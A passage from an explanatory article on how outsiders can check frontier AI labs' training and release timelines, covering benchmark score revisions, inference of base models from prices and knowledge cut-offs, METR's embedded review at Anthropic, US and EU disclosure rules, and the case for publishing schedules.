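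Noise is a plausible explanation for small changes, such as the rise in Astra's coding score from 57.7 to 57.9, but a less convincing one for the change in its hallucination rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Luck alone would produce a difference of at least 2.2 points between two independent runs about one time in 20 if the test had 500 questions, and almost never if it had 5,000. Both OpenAI models' rates also fell together and then returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI changed the grading or the settings for both and then reversed the change.

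Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions to get the highest score. OpenAI noted on the page that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", so readers could tell they weren't typical results. But that note doesn't explain why the scores for rivals' models changed.

This reveals little about OpenAI's timing. The revisions took hours, which is too short for more RL, so a higher score in the second version wasn't a late gain from training. OpenAI's mention of the "exact checkpoint" leaves open whether every figure in the post came from the same one, so a launch post is poor evidence of when the lab froze the model. Meta had a similar problem in 2025, when it denied reports that it had published Llama 4 scores from an internal version. LeCun, by then its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged"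 the results.

### Reconstructing a schedule from outside

Outsiders also try to work out which releases share a base model. If two do, the second probably came from more post-training, and the time between them gives some indication of how long that took. After GPT-5.5 was released, people in an online discussion tried this for OpenAI's recent models, using prices and knowledge cut-offs.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, input and output | Stated knowledge cut-off |
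|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1.25 and $10 | 30 September 2024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | $1.75 and $14 | 31 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | $1.75 and $14 | 31 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 and $15 | 31 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | $5 and $30 | 1 December 2025 |

They reasoned that a later knowledge cut-off together with a higher price suggests a new and larger base model. On that basis, they inferred that GPT-5.2 had a new base, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 reused it, and GPT-5.5 had another new one. They suggested that OpenAI first releases each base model with just enough RL to beat its predecessor, then improves it with more RL until the next base is ready. This would avoid sudden jumps in ability and allow frequent releases.

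A second method is to ask each model when various people died and plot its accuracy by month of death. Models built on the same base model should have similar gaps in their knowledge, with accuracy dipping in the same months. GPT-5.1's pattern was much the same as that of GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.2's was different, which supports the idea that GPT-5.2 has a new base model.

But this history conflicts with The Next Web's report on GPT-5.5 and with Kourabi and Patel's account of the GPT-5 series, neither of which allows for a new base model at GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have added newer data to an old base model, which would move the cut-off without a new pretraining run. It could also have raised prices for other reasons. For example, GPT-5.4 accepted far longer inputs than GPT-5.2, which may explain its higher price.

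The memory tests have their own weaknesses. A model may know when someone died but refuse to answer, or insist that the date is still in the future. Recent deaths also appear in fewer documents, so accuracy falls before the training data end. For GPT-5.5, the memory test suggested that the base model's data ended around the end of 2024, 11 months before the cut-off OpenAI states. An outsider using the earlier date could conclude that the base model had existed for more than a year before release, but OpenAI's date leaves less than five months for all the work between the cut-off and release.

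Codenames can be just as misleading. In late 2025 The Information reported on two OpenAI projects, Shallotpeat and Garlic, which were meant to fix problems with pretraining. Some people assumed Garlic was GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI staff posted jokes about garlic when that model came out. Garlic was reportedly still in post-training on 2 December, which would have left OpenAI nine days to finish training and testing it if it became GPT-5.2, or 65 days if it became GPT-5.3-Codex. It may also have been an experiment that never shipped. The codename Spud is more useful because later reporting matched it to GPT-5.5.

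Release gaps can't give the length of an RL run on their own either. Each release date is the date of the freeze plus the time spent preparing that version, so for two successive releases:

**Gap between freezes = gap between releases − (second preparation time − first preparation time)**

Suppose a lab releases two models four weeks apart, and each took between 2 and 10 weeks to prepare after its freeze. If the first took 10 weeks and the second took 2, the lab froze the second model 12 weeks after the first. If the first took 2 weeks and the second took 10, the lab froze the second model four weeks before the first. A four-week gap between releases is therefore consistent with a long extra run or with none.

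A product can also change when the model hasn't. Tech Trenches reported that on 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its coding tool, and kept it there until 7 April. Anthropic announced the change only inside the product. An executive at the chip company AMD analyzed 6,852 sessions and found that the median length of the visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. Anyone who measured only the tool's performance in those weeks could have mistaken the new setting for a new checkpoint.

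These methods work best for ruling things out. If a leak shows that a model was still in pretraining on a certain day, its RL can't have finished before then. The theory that OpenAI releases a new base with little RL and then adds more RL in later releases is much harder to test. It predicted that GPT-5.6 would be a stronger version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI did release a GPT-5.6, but this is weak evidence for the theory because almost any other theory would have predicted the same thing.

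### What METR could see inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork if the lab gives them access to its data and staff. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported on 5 November, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic had invited them to review internal data and interview staff, WSOC-TV reported. The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier came from this review.

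The estimate is uncertain, and METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. It attributed most of the gain to AI helping researchers rather than to AI working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of data they can't see, which is still better than having only Anthropic's judgement.

The finding matters for timing because a week of work now produces more than it did. At twice the speed, six weeks of progress equals 12 weeks at the previous year's rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives about 8 to 18 weeks. This only partly supports Amodei's claim that six weeks is a substantial delay, because Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while its other research continues. Old release gaps also become a poor guide, since an improvement similar to one that took a lab four months in 2025 may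 have taken less time in late 2026.

Neither Tech Trenches nor WSOC-TV reported any finding about how long Anthropic's RL runs were or why it released models when it did. METR could probably have learned about the delay. Its researchers were at the company until three days after the prospectus appeared, so if Anthropic made the decision "recently", as it told investors, they were probably there at the time. An evaluator who had recorded the planned start date in September could have answered Tech Trenches' objection by reporting that date.

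Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. Thezvi argues that they don't have all of that access, because even a company acting in good faith has intellectual property to protect. Thezvi made a similar complaint about OpenAI's evaluators. A training schedule is much less sensitive than a training method, so it should be one of the easier things to let evaluators check.

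### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require frontier labs to report on their models, but none requires them to publish their training schedules. Before two of the three were passed, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs. RL has since made that assumption less reliable.

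California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for RL and other later training. A developer must publish a transparency report, including the release date, before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from using models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries aren't public.

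The law does not define "substantially modified". A lab that extends its RL run by two weeks before the first release doesn't need to interpret the term, because it has to publish a report for the new model anyway. If it instead ships the week-10 checkpoint and releases the improved version later, it has to decide whether the change is substantial. A company that gives the update its own name and advertises large gains would find it hard to argue that the change isn't substantial, but the answer is less clear for an update released quietly.

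New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't cover any release in 2026. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, and it requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a company has to assess risks during development and give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report when it puts a model on the market. It must also keep a record of how long training took, which regulators can request but the public can't.

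Under the European Commission's guidelines, anything a lab does to its own model after the main pretraining run counts as further development of the same model. An extended RL run therefore doesn't create a new model, however much the model improves, but the lab must update its safety report if the extra training undermines its earlier conclusions about risk. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Olmo team's 21-day extension used roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, so it would have been well below that threshold even if another company had done it.

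Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes the two state laws as transparency laws. Amodei has defended transparency as a first step because the information could help governments write stricter rules later. The article objects that this is slow if, as he believes, very powerful AI is only a year or two away. Companies can also comply without revealing how they really make decisions. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept a separate one as its own policy, so a reader has to know which one governed a release.

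Federal law could also override these state rules. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic was promoting a federal bill that would have replaced state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Two days after the full draft became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

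### The case for secrecy

Labs have legitimate reasons to keep their schedules private. A competitor that knew when an RL run would end could launch just before the lab's release, or hold back a better model to release just after. It might also infer from the run's length how much compute the lab uses for RL and how well its training recipe works. If a lab published the date its pretraining would end, thieves would know when there were new weights worth stealing.

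These arguments are strong before a release and much weaker afterwards. Rivals can't time a launch against a model that is already out, and a thief learns from the launch that the weights exist. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it disclosed the month the model had finished training. The security argument is also harder for Anthropic to make, because it announced in advance that it planned to start pretraining in January. A company that can publish the month a run will begin can probably also publish how long the previous run took.

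If a lab needs to keep its dates secret, it could show its schedule to an evaluator who agrees to report only whether the lab kept to it. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the schedule before the run. This is a short code calculated from the document, and changing a single date would change the code. After the release, the lab would publish the schedule so that anyone could check it against the code. A match would prove that the lab wrote the schedule before any delay, but not that staff meant to follow it. A lab could also cheat by publishing codes for several schedules and later revealing only the most flattering one, unless it had to publish exactly one code for each run.

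After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called in Fortune (2026) for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions to slow down, though he considered the temporary changes a good first step. Showing an outsider the schedule beforehand is a smaller requirement, but without it any claim about a delay is hard to verify.

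### Questions to ask about a release

1. Which date moved: the start of pretraining, the end of the RL run, the start of internal use or general release?
2. Did anyone outside the lab know the original date before the lab announced the delay?
3. When the lab says the model "finished training", does it mean pretraining or all training?
4. When did the lab freeze the checkpoint it shipped, and how many days did testers have with that version?
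5. Do the published scores come from the model customers can use, at a setting they can buy?
6. When did staff start using the model, and did they use it to build the next one?
7. Who supplied each date, and what would that person or company lose if it were wrong?
8. Would late chips, weak test scores or a rival's launch have produced the same dates?
9. What would the lab have had to find to make it wait longer?
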